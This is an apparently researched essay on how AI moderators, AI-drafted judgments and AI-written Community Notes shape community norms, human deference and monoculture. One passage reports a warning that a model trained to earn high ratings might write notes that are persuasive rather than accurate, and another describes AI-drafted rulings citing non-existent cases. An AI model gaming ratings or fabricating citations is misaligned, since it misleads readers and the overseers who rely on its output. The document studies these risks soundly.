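| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the lowest threshold, the flag tripled the chance that an editor would undo an edit. It also narrowed the gap in revert rates between editors with accounts and those without, whom Wikipedia's volunteers have long watched more closely. In the English edition, flagging raised the rate from 4.6% to 14.3% for editors with accounts and from 13.5% to 19.2% for those without. The volunteers may have kept the same standard throughout and merely examined edits they would otherwise have missed.

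TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested whether flags led to worse decisions by counting reverts that a third editor then undid. For edits by people without accounts, flagging reduced the share of reverts that were undone from 3.08% to 2.81% at the middle threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest. The researchers take this as a sign that flags made enforcement fairer by the community's own standards. But the third editor could have seen the flag too, and may have left the revert alone because of it. The reduction is also small, and the researchers found none for editors who had accounts but no profile page.

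### Bots and volunteers on Reddit

Reddit's AutoModerator is a simpler system. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), it began as a third-party bot, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. A community's moderators write rules for it, such as a list of words to look for, and it removes or flags anything that matches, or warns the author.

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2024) examines how volunteer moderators' work changed when 156 Reddit communities adopted bots. The volunteers did 20.9% more policing, particularly of subjective rules, and were more likely to stay on as moderators. In larger communities, they also gave more explanations and suggestions. An earlier version, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, found the increase mainly in communities with many users and detailed guidelines. Communities choose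 when to adopt a bot, so cause and effect are harder to separate than in a study that uses a fixed threshold. Still, the results support the hope that volunteers will give more attention to hard cases if software handles the easy ones.

That division of labour depended on the bots' limits. Qinglai He, who had moderated a Reddit community, told the Wisconsin School of Business that bots could handle only simple, objective tasks. The community's first rule was that a visualisation must be of high quality, and its moderators mostly left that judgment to people. A language model will give an answer on both quality and banned words. A community that uses one no longer has to leave its subjective rules to volunteers, so the extra human policing of those rules may not recur.

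### When moderators disagree

Moderators are also likely to disagree when they apply subjective rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals. It left out everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 so that language models would not affect the results. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

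Moderators disagreed most where they had to guess what a user intended. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which members of one community invade another to sway its discussions, were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators seldom disagreed about formatting, links or spam. These comparisons cover only the 594,000 of 3.7 million comments that had a usable reason in the log.

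Many of the disputes were between a person and a crude filter. In one community, AutoModerator removed a comment about education because "entrenched" contains "tren", which moderators had listed to block a banned topic. In the disputes Alipour and colleagues examined, 95% of the bots' first actions were removals, while 69% of the human moderators' were approvals. Cases with at least one bot accounted for 46% of disputed actions, but 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. These two figures use different units and are hard to reconcile. Neither gives the bots' error rate, because a wrong removal that nobody reviews never becomes a dispute.

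In some political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for containing words such as "idiot", even when the commenter was laughing at himself, and the human moderators rarely objected. The moderation log would look the same whether they wanted a strict ban on the word or had stopped checking, so the log alone can't establish whether the filter was enforcing the community's norm or creating one.

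Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed cases set precedents. When two moderators disagree, their team has to work out where the boundary lies. The team then has an example to follow, newer moderators learn from it, and the team's standards move closer together. Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the person they overruled, which the researchers interpret as experienced moderators correcting novices. The gap is small for a group in which some had joined a decade earlier.

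The argument is plausible but untested. The logs record approvals and removals but not the private conversations where moderators explain their decisions, and the researchers did not check whether later rulings followed the outcome of a dispute. Many disputes probably set no precedent. For example, when a moderator restored a comment that contained "entrenched", nobody learned anything new about the banned topic. The share of cases that help define a norm is therefore likely well below one in seven.

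### Settling a case without a dispute

Suppose three volunteers on the forum disagree about whether sneers at a group are personal attacks. Two would remove them and one would not, so they remove about 60 out of 90 such remarks, depending on who is on duty. Some of these rulings start arguments, in which the third volunteer explains that regulars use such phrases affectionately. An AI moderator that learns the majority's view may remove all 90. The forum's log then shows a settled norm that the volunteers never agreed on, and the next version of the model will learn from 90 consistent examples.

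The forum benefits because members now get the same ruling for the same remark, and a stable rule is easier to coordinate around. But it has lost the third volunteer's reasons, her chance to persuade the other two, and the evidence that the case was unsettled. She might have been right about the regulars. The loss is small if she can still reopen the question and the owners change the model when she persuades the other two. Otherwise, the AI moderator has turned a two-to-one split into a rule without anyone deciding to do so.

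Moderators achieve some things by negotiation that they could not achieve by applying the rules more consistently. For *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities and watched some of them at work. One community banned self-promotion but allowed it on Fridays. A UFO discussion group opened a channel with looser rules so that members could argue without disrupting everyone else. Moderators often read the author's profile and past posts, as well as neighbouring threads, before ruling on a comment.

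The researchers came from a consultancy and Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds moderation tools. Jigsaw used the findings to design a prototype in which moderators describe a guideline in their own words and a language model scores how well each comment fits it. Such a tool could give moderators more time for this kind of negotiation if they use the scores to find cases worth discussing, but it would end the discussion if they remove every comment below a cut-off score.

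Alipour and colleagues also tested how well six language models could predict the final decision in 24,000 logged cases. Each model received the comment with the community's name, description and rules. The best of them, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute and 0.59 where a person had corrected a bot. Where people had disagreed with one another, it scored about 0.51, little better than guessing. (The measure is an F1 score averaged over approvals and removals, on a sample with equal numbers of each.)

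The researchers suspect that more capable models may not solve the problem, but their test can't establish this. The test did not give the models the thread, which human moderators can read, and newer models are considerably stronger than those tested. It also treated whatever the last moderator did as the correct answer, an error O'Herlihy and Català call the agreement trap. A low score on these cases is better evidence that the norm was unsettled than that the model misunderstood it.

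### Users, an AI system and professionals

Moderators may agree with one another but disagree with the community's members. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared how users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same ten uncivil comments from the comment sections of AOL, a US news portal. OpenWeb, the company that moderates those sections, surveyed 863 registered users, who saw only the text of each comment, without the thread or anyone else's ruling, and said whether it should be removed.

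Users chose to keep the comments in 66% of their 8,588 decisions. The AI system had let seven of the ten comments appear, and the professionals had approved five. Users' decisions matched the AI system's 65% of the time and the professionals' 54% of the time. Both figures are low, because given how often each side approved comments, users would have agreed with the AI system about 56% of the time by chance and with the professionals 50%. The AI system also had an easier task, because it only chose whether a comment should appear before or after a professional checked it.

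The AI system and the professionals disagreed on four comments: both hate speech comments, one of the two that exposed private information, and one of the two sexually explicit ones. Most users sided with the AI system on three of the four and were almost evenly split on the other. Even when the AI system and the professionals agreed, users did not always agree with them. The AI system held back one personal attack and a professional then blocked it, but 56% of users would have published it.

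On the practice view, that result makes it hard to say whether AOL's norm forbids the comment. The rulings forbid it, but practice also includes what members tolerate. In 35% of decisions to keep a comment, users said that it was uncivil but not bad enough to remove. Users wanted the comment removed only 34% of the time, but they found something wrong with it about 57% of the time if those decisions are included. Many of them apparently accepted the classification and objected only to the removal. A researcher who recorded only whether users wanted a comment removed would overstate their disagreement about the norm.

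Barnoy measured members' own judgments, which most of the field research does not, but he did so only once, so we can't tell from his results whether the AI system had changed them. The small gap between users and the AI system might mean that the system had learned from users, that users had learned from the system, or that both were lenient for separate reasons. If the system's rulings had influenced users, people who post comments should be closer to it than those who only read, since they have probably dealt with moderation more. Barnoy found no reliable difference between these groups. This is weak evidence against such influence, because the study used only ten comments and readers also see the results of moderation.

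An experiment shows that a language model's judgments can affect people's choices, at least briefly. In *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025), participants chose between comments that a model had scored from 0 to 10 for qualities such as being constructive. The interface showed the result as an "Expert Score". Participants chose the comment the model preferred 50.9% of the time when they saw only how popular the comments were, and 68.5% of the time when they also saw the Expert Score. They may have changed their minds about what makes a good comment, or they may have been following an expert's advice. To tell which, Wu and Zhao would have needed to hide the scores again and see whether the preference lasted.

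### Obeying without agreeing

Members can also change what they post while still rejecting the ruling. In *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (2023), Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender and sexual minorities. In the previous year, a platform had removed each person's content or account for reasons they disagreed with. Platforms often fail to explain removals clearly, so users develop "folk theories", their own explanations of how moderation works.

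The interviewees' theories typically explained why a platform had removed something that its guidelines allowed, or how the guidelines were biased against people like them. The interviewees also judged removals against their sense of what the platform was for, which the researchers call its "spirit". Some then changed their behaviour or wording, some used the platform less, and some left. A study of compliance would count those who changed their behaviour as successes for the moderation system, even though they had not accepted the platform's reasons for removing their posts. Mayworm and colleagues recruited people who disagreed with a removal, so the interviews show that people can change their behaviour without agreeing, but not how often they do.

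An automated filter can change a community's vocabulary without changing its norms. If a filter removes posts that contain a certain word, and people start using another word for the same thing, the old word will become rare. Newcomers may learn only the new word and never know that it was a substitute. But members may still discuss the same subjects and approve of the same conduct. A researcher would need to compare how members judge the old wording, the new wording, and the conduct itself before concluding that the norm had changed.

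Departures can change a community's norm without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 60 of the forum's 100 active members regard "you people never learn" as a personal attack and 40 do not. If 20 of the 40 leave because the AI moderator keeps removing their remarks, 75% of the remaining members will regard it as an attack. Surveys before and after would show a clear shift in opinion, and the remaining members would make the judgments and hear the appeals. Something similar may have happened on Wikipedia, where newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay. To separate the effects of departures and persuasion, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

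Appeals and reversals show open resistance, but the rates vary widely with what researchers count. On the English Wikipedia, third editors undid about 3% of reverts of unregistered users' edits near the two higher thresholds. On Reddit, a person restored what a bot had removed in 93% of the disputed sequences that began with a bot and ended with a person. In the European Union, outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The Wikipedia figure covers all such reverts, while the other two cover only cases that someone had already challenged. As with the forum's unappealed removals, a low rate need not mean that members accept the rulings.

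The studies compare as follows. A dash means that a study did not measure that thing.

| Study | System or setting | Compliance | Enforcement | What members take the norm to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Facebook classifier for violence and incitement, 2022 | Fewer later violations, by Facebook's own count | — | — |
| Halfaker and colleagues | Wikipedia's bots and reverting tools, up to 2011 | — | More reverts of well-meaning newcomers | Indirect: policies became harder to change, with no established link to the tools |
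| TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Machine-learning flags on 23 Wikipedias, 2019–20 | — | Up to three times as many reverts | Indirect: third editors undid slightly fewer reverts |
| He and colleagues | Bots in 156 Reddit communities | — | 20.9% more policing by volunteers | — |
| Alipour and colleagues | Bots and volunteers in 24 Reddit communities, up to 2022 | — | Disputed cases made up about one in seven actions | Indirect: disputes suggest where a norm was unsettled |
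| Barnoy | AI system and professional moderators at AOL | — | Rulings on ten comments | Direct, but at one time only |
| Wu and Zhao | Language-model scores in an experiment | More choices that matched the scores | — | — |
| Mayworm and colleagues | Moderation on several social media platforms | Users' reports of changed behaviour and wording | Users' reports of removals | Users' own accounts, at one time only |

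## What happens when AI drafts the decision and a person approves it?

The usual remedy for the loop is to have a person approve each ruling before it takes effect. Suppose the forum's owners adopt this remedy, so the AI moderator only drafts removals and a volunteer accepts or rejects each draft. The log now contains only new human decisions, but none of them is an independent human judgment, which is a classification a person makes without seeing the AI system's answer. The volunteer can still correct the AI moderator if she rejects the drafts she would have decided differently on her own.

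A moderator's approval rate doesn't show how much the AI's drafts influence her decisions. Suppose she approves 95 of 100 drafted removals. Without the drafts, she might have removed the same 95 comments, or only 70 of them, in which case the drafts changed her decision on 25. The log would be the same either way. To measure the influence, the owners would have to hide the drafts from some moderators and compare their decisions with the others'.

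### Labels that move towards the suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared how people labelled text with and without AI suggestions, using 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw only the excerpt. Others also saw GPT-4's suggested themes, either as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

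A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had suggestions, depending on the format. All five agreed on 8% of the themes without suggestions, and on 38% when the form highlighted the themes in advance.

Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as without them.

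Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were identical in both tests. When the researchers repeated the exercise with suggestions from Meta's Llama model, its score rose even more, from 0.44 to 0.79. A forum that uses approved drafts as reference labels would inflate its AI moderator's score in the same way, even without retraining it.

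The change also affected what a reader would conclude about the community. Unaided annotators found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found this motive in 19.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. Anyone checking for 20 themes will overlook some, and a suggestion may have reminded annotators of a theme they would have accepted anyway. The unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and the study had no better standard for deciding who was right. Crowdworkers may also defer to suggestions more easily than people who know the community. The experiment didn't test whether the annotators' own standards had changed, so it provides no estimate of *a* in the two-line model.

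### People who do not defer

Other experiments found much less deference. In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make administrative judgments with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In three experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but participants could still have relied heavily on both.

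Field evidence from American courts is more direct. Imai and colleagues, in "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making" (2023), analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score before ruling on bail. In the early data, seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such scores. Stevenson found in "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018) that bail decisions changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits.

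Much of the contrast probably comes from the difference between the tasks. A risk score gives one more fact to a judge who already has a view about bail, and she still has to decide herself. A suggested label is already a complete answer, so the annotator only has to accept it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a person's presence matters less than whether she has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest what the machine proposes, since without these her approval is only a formality.

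It also matters whether reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's draft. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, for example by requiring them to answer first. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation, but participants liked them least. A forum that adopted such a design would get better evidence from its volunteers but might find it harder to keep them.

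### Community Notes: AI writes and people rate

The largest public test of human approval of AI drafts is Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) write short notes that correct or add context to posts. X displays the notes that enough other users rate as helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) defended this arrangement before it began, arguing that people trust a note because of who evaluates it rather than who drafts it.

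The rating rule is stricter than a majority vote. An algorithm treats each rating (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) as a sum:

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this particular rater is. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, from patterns in past ratings. Their product represents how much the rater's viewpoint inclines her to like the note. The note's helpfulness score is *i*ₙ, and X displays the note if this score is high enough.

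Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, all equally generous, judge two notes. The first gets a "helpful" rating from 90% of the left-leaning raters and 10% of the right-leaning ones, or 74% of all raters. The second gets one from 70% of each group. The first note would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes the split over it to viewpoint. It estimates that a neutral rater would have a 50% chance of rating the first note helpful and a 70% chance of rating the second helpful, so it gives the second note the higher score.

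On the forum, an AI moderator's removal stands unless someone appeals. A note on X stays hidden until about ten people have rated it and raters who usually disagree have found it helpful, so silence doesn't count as approval. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, shows the effect of this rule from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. Raters definitively rejected only 2.3% of the AI notes. Most of the rest never got a verdict, either because too few people rated them or because their support came from one side.

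Raters seem to prefer AI notes, but by less than those display rates imply, because the human notes in that comparison include notes by anyone on any subject. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the 1,614 notes that Li and Bakker's AI writer published between November 2025 and January 2026, and 18% of the human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Individual ratings favoured the AI notes most among politically neutral raters and least at the extremes, especially on the right. X labels AI notes, so some raters may have been responding to the label.

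#### How ratings train the writers

AI-written notes grew from a small share to a majority within a year. In autumn 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the publication Indicator. In September, six accounts wrote 55%, and DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X ran all six.

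Those six accounts use a system called the Community Writer, which its developers describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Past ratings influence it at almost every step:

1. A model trained on which posts received approved notes chooses posts to write about.
2. Two language models research each post and draft notes. X trained one of them, a version of its Grok model, on what raters had found helpful.
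3. Several filters discard weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve the note. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
4. After submission, a further model checks the ratings every minute and can withdraw the note after as few as three.

Ratings also determine how many notes an AI writer may submit. X scores each writer by subtracting the number of notes raters reject from the number they approve, then dividing by the number submitted, leaving out undecided notes with few ratings. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500.

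In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 of them. Raters approved about 3,600 and turned down or ignored the other 91%, so approval was far from automatic. But software had already discarded five drafts for every one that people saw. The filters learned from raters' past judgments, and raters can't correct a filter that wrongly discards a draft, because they never see the draft. The list of recent failures also includes notes that the Community Writer withdrew after a few early ratings because it predicted that raters would reject them, and these notes then serve as examples of failure for the next draft.

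X has some protection against this. Anyone can still write a note on any post, and the model that chooses posts learns from approved notes by all writers. In June, 30% of the posts with an approved note had no AI note.

#### What raters can and cannot correct

Raters are best placed to correct AI writers on the norm of which posts deserve a public correction. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only making a joke. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they depend on raters to point out when a false statement is harmless.

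Raters are less able to supply a missing note. In June, 42% of posts with an approved note had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no reason to propose an alternative. That may be right, but those people had already read the AI system's account of what was wrong with the post. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes for the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

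The rating rule guards against partisan slant but not against mistakes that both sides share. Li, De and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn high ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive rather than accurate. The rule can also block accurate notes. DiResta, who studies election rumours, runs her own AI writer and approves its drafts before raters see them. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she describes a viral claim that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials and the Associated Press disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

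An approved note applies only to its own post and doesn't bind later raters. It influences later notes mainly as training material and as an example for the filters. Li, De and colleagues suggested reusing approved notes on similar posts. One group's approval would then work much more like a precedent.

### Courts and arbitration

A judgment can bind people who were never involved in the case, so courts have more reason than X does to care who wrote it. In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited non-existent cases. As Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, the province's courts responded with joint guidelines. These allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons.

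Quebec's rule treats drafting as part of deciding. Other courts are less precise about what counts as deciding. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out safeguards. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* summarises the principle as allowing AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions. Scottish Legal News also reports that the government plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research. A judge who used one could start from a model's selection of what matters even if she wrote her whole judgment herself.

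South African judges were using AI before the rules for it were ready. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) mentions a judge who had ChatGPT reconcile car payments. A judicial conference in July 2026 called for clear rules on permitted and prohibited uses, but the draft policy was still unfinished in October. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) describes *FJL v TGO* as among the country's first cases on the subject. In that case, Judge Opperman wrote separately to insist that the judiciary control how courts develop, buy and use AI.

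Judges relied on other people's drafts long before AI. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the lawyer Dario Milo recalls writing the first draft of an arbitration award as a trainee in 1999. The losing company found out from the arbitrator's bill and complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

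Milo's draft was based on views that the arbitrator had already formed and explained to him, and the arbitrator then made substantive changes. A judge can use an AI system in the same way by deciding the case first and telling the system what to write. If the system instead produces the outcome and the reasons together, the judge reads the arguments for one side before she has made up her mind. The finished judgment may look the same in both cases.

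Arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. It drafts the award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues. The parties' consent to this procedure answers the objection in Milo's case, but it doesn't make the human arbitrator's review more independent.

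Required review is sometimes skipped. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help draft two rulings. Both rulings contained serious errors and had gone out before the usual checks. The judges withdrew them after lawyers pointed out the mistakes. Such incidents came to light because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A plausible but slightly altered statement of a legal test would be much harder to notice.

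There is little evidence on whether AI drafts change outcomes. In "Judge AI" (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had done roughly the opposite. If judges deferred to drafts from such a model, they would probably decide more cases by precedent. But no judge in the study saw an AI draft, and newer models may reason differently. Courts also don't publish the drafts that judges reject, so outsiders can't calculate how often judges overrule them.

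#### From draft to precedent

Suppose an employment tribunal must decide whether "you people never learn" was abusive when a manager said it to his team. An AI system drafts a judgment in the manager's favour, on the ground that a remark to a group isn't abusive unless it singles out a member. The judge agrees with the result, but her reason is that the team had been joking. She finds the draft well written and signs it.

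The worker appeals. The appeal court has only the written reasons, finds them sound and adopts the sentence about groups, which then binds lower tribunals. Lawyers cite it, textbooks repeat it, and employers rewrite their policies to match. Companies that build legal AI systems add the judgment to the material their models learn from or search. The next AI draft then cites a real case for the rule, and a judge who checks the citation will find that it supports the draft.

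A later court can overturn the rule, but only if someone brings a suitable case and can afford to argue it. Precedent depends on the court's authority, not on who wrote the text, so the rule would bind even if everyone knew an AI had drafted it. The first judge could have prevented this by writing down her own reason before reading the draft.

Arbitration awards and most tribunal decisions don't bind other tribunals, and awards are often confidential. They can still influence later cases as training data for AI. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past construction awards. If it retrains the system on awards that the system drafted, those awards will shape later ones.

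### Public administration

Officials decide far more cases than judges do and often have less time for each. In 2024, Nevada's employment department contracted with Google for a system that reads transcripts of appeal hearings about unemployment benefits and drafts a ruling for a human referee to check. The department wanted to clear a backlog, and officials expected each ruling to take minutes instead of hours. A referee can't easily form her own view of a hearing in a few minutes. The claimant can appeal further, and the ruling doesn't bind later referees, but enough similar rulings can become the department's practice.

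AI can also prepare the material an official uses to make a decision. In 2025, the UK Home Office published an evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, and 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Neither figure measures whether the summaries changed any decisions.

The EU's data protection rules restrict significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Under that test, an agency can't avoid the rules merely by having an official approve whatever the machine produces. But to apply the test, a court needs to know how often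 the official departs from the machine's answer, and why.

### Peer review at AI conferences

Researchers who review papers for AI conferences often draft their reviews with AI, frequently without telling anyone. In "Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" (2024), Liang and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release, depending on the conference. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which fits Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's point about time. The wording of reviews also changed, with "meticulous" becoming about 35 times as common in reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

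Use has grown since then. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs classified 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but this one would have to be wrong very often for such reviews to be rare.

AI-assisted reviews also seem to give slightly higher scores. "The AI Review Lottery" (Latona et al., 2024) examined ICLR papers that received both AI-assisted and human-written reviews. When the two kinds of review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to get in if they had at least one AI-assisted review. The study compared similar papers, but reviewers who use AI may be more lenient to begin with, so the AI drafts may not have raised the scores.

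In an experiment at ICLR in 2025, reviewers first wrote their own reviews, and an AI system then sent randomly selected reviewers suggestions for making vague or unprofessional comments clearer. According to Thakkar and colleagues in "Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?" (2025), 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Some of the others may have been too busy to respond. Each reviewer had formed a view of the paper before the system commented, and that view stayed on record whether or not the reviewer revised the review.

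The area chair, a senior researcher who reads all the reviews of a paper and recommends whether to accept it, can overrule a review. Nobody knows how often area chairs overrule AI-drafted reviews, because they usually can't be sure which ones those are. A review doesn't bind anyone who reviews a later paper, but ICLR publishes its reviews, and researchers use them to train and test AI reviewers. If Pangram's estimate is right, about a fifth of the 2026 reviews came from AI, so a new system that closely matched them would partly be matching the output of other AI systems.

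## Does the loop make norms more alike and slower to change?

An AI moderator can change one forum's norm without making it more like another forum's. Homogenization, the loss of differences between communities' norms, becomes a risk when many communities get their rulings from the same model or from models that make the same mistakes. Few forums can afford to build a model, so most that want an AI moderator will use one from a small number of companies.

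Suppose the gardening forum's members regard a comment as a personal attack if it scores below 0.70 on the civility scale, while the football forum's members draw the line at 0.30. "You people never learn" scores 0.45, which puts it between the two lines. Both forums install the same AI moderator, whose line is at 0.50. As in the two-line model, members move a fifth of the way towards the moderator's line in each round. How much of the difference survives depends on how the forums retrain the moderator:

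| Arrangement | Gardening forum's final line | Football forum's final line | Share of the original difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forums use one model and never retrain it | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Both forums use one model, retrained on their combined logs | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Each forum retrains its own copy, and people supply 10% of the labels | 0.57 | 0.43 | 33% |
| Each forum retrains its own copy, and people supply 50% of the labels | 0.64 | 0.36 | 71% |

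With a single shared model, the football forum's line passes 0.45 in the seventh round, and from then on the sneer counts as an attack on either forum. If each forum retrains its own copy, they keep disagreeing about the sneer. But if people supply only a tenth of the labels, the lines still end up much closer together, and the gardeners come to accept a remark scoring 0.60 that they used to condemn.

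### One algorithm, many decisions

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after farms that all grow the same crop and can lose it to the same disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that even without such a disaster, employers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, although the algorithm would be more accurate than people for any one employer alone. Employers who share an algorithm all overlook the same good candidates, while those who judge separately make different mistakes, so one may hire someone another has overlooked.

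In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to different algorithms that share components, such as training data. They found that shared training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes everywhere. Results were mixed for shared foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular tasks) and depended on how developers adapted them. That fits the forum example, in which retraining separate copies preserved some of the difference.

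*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in one type of hiring market. But this result concerns how well a market matches people to jobs, and a set of forums could satisfy most of their members even as their norms became more alike.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Choosing different models would protect communities from monoculture only if the models' mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for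 guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share more of the mistakes they still make.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain all of the difference.

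Later studies found similar patterns on other tasks:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided only as much information as about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.
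- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

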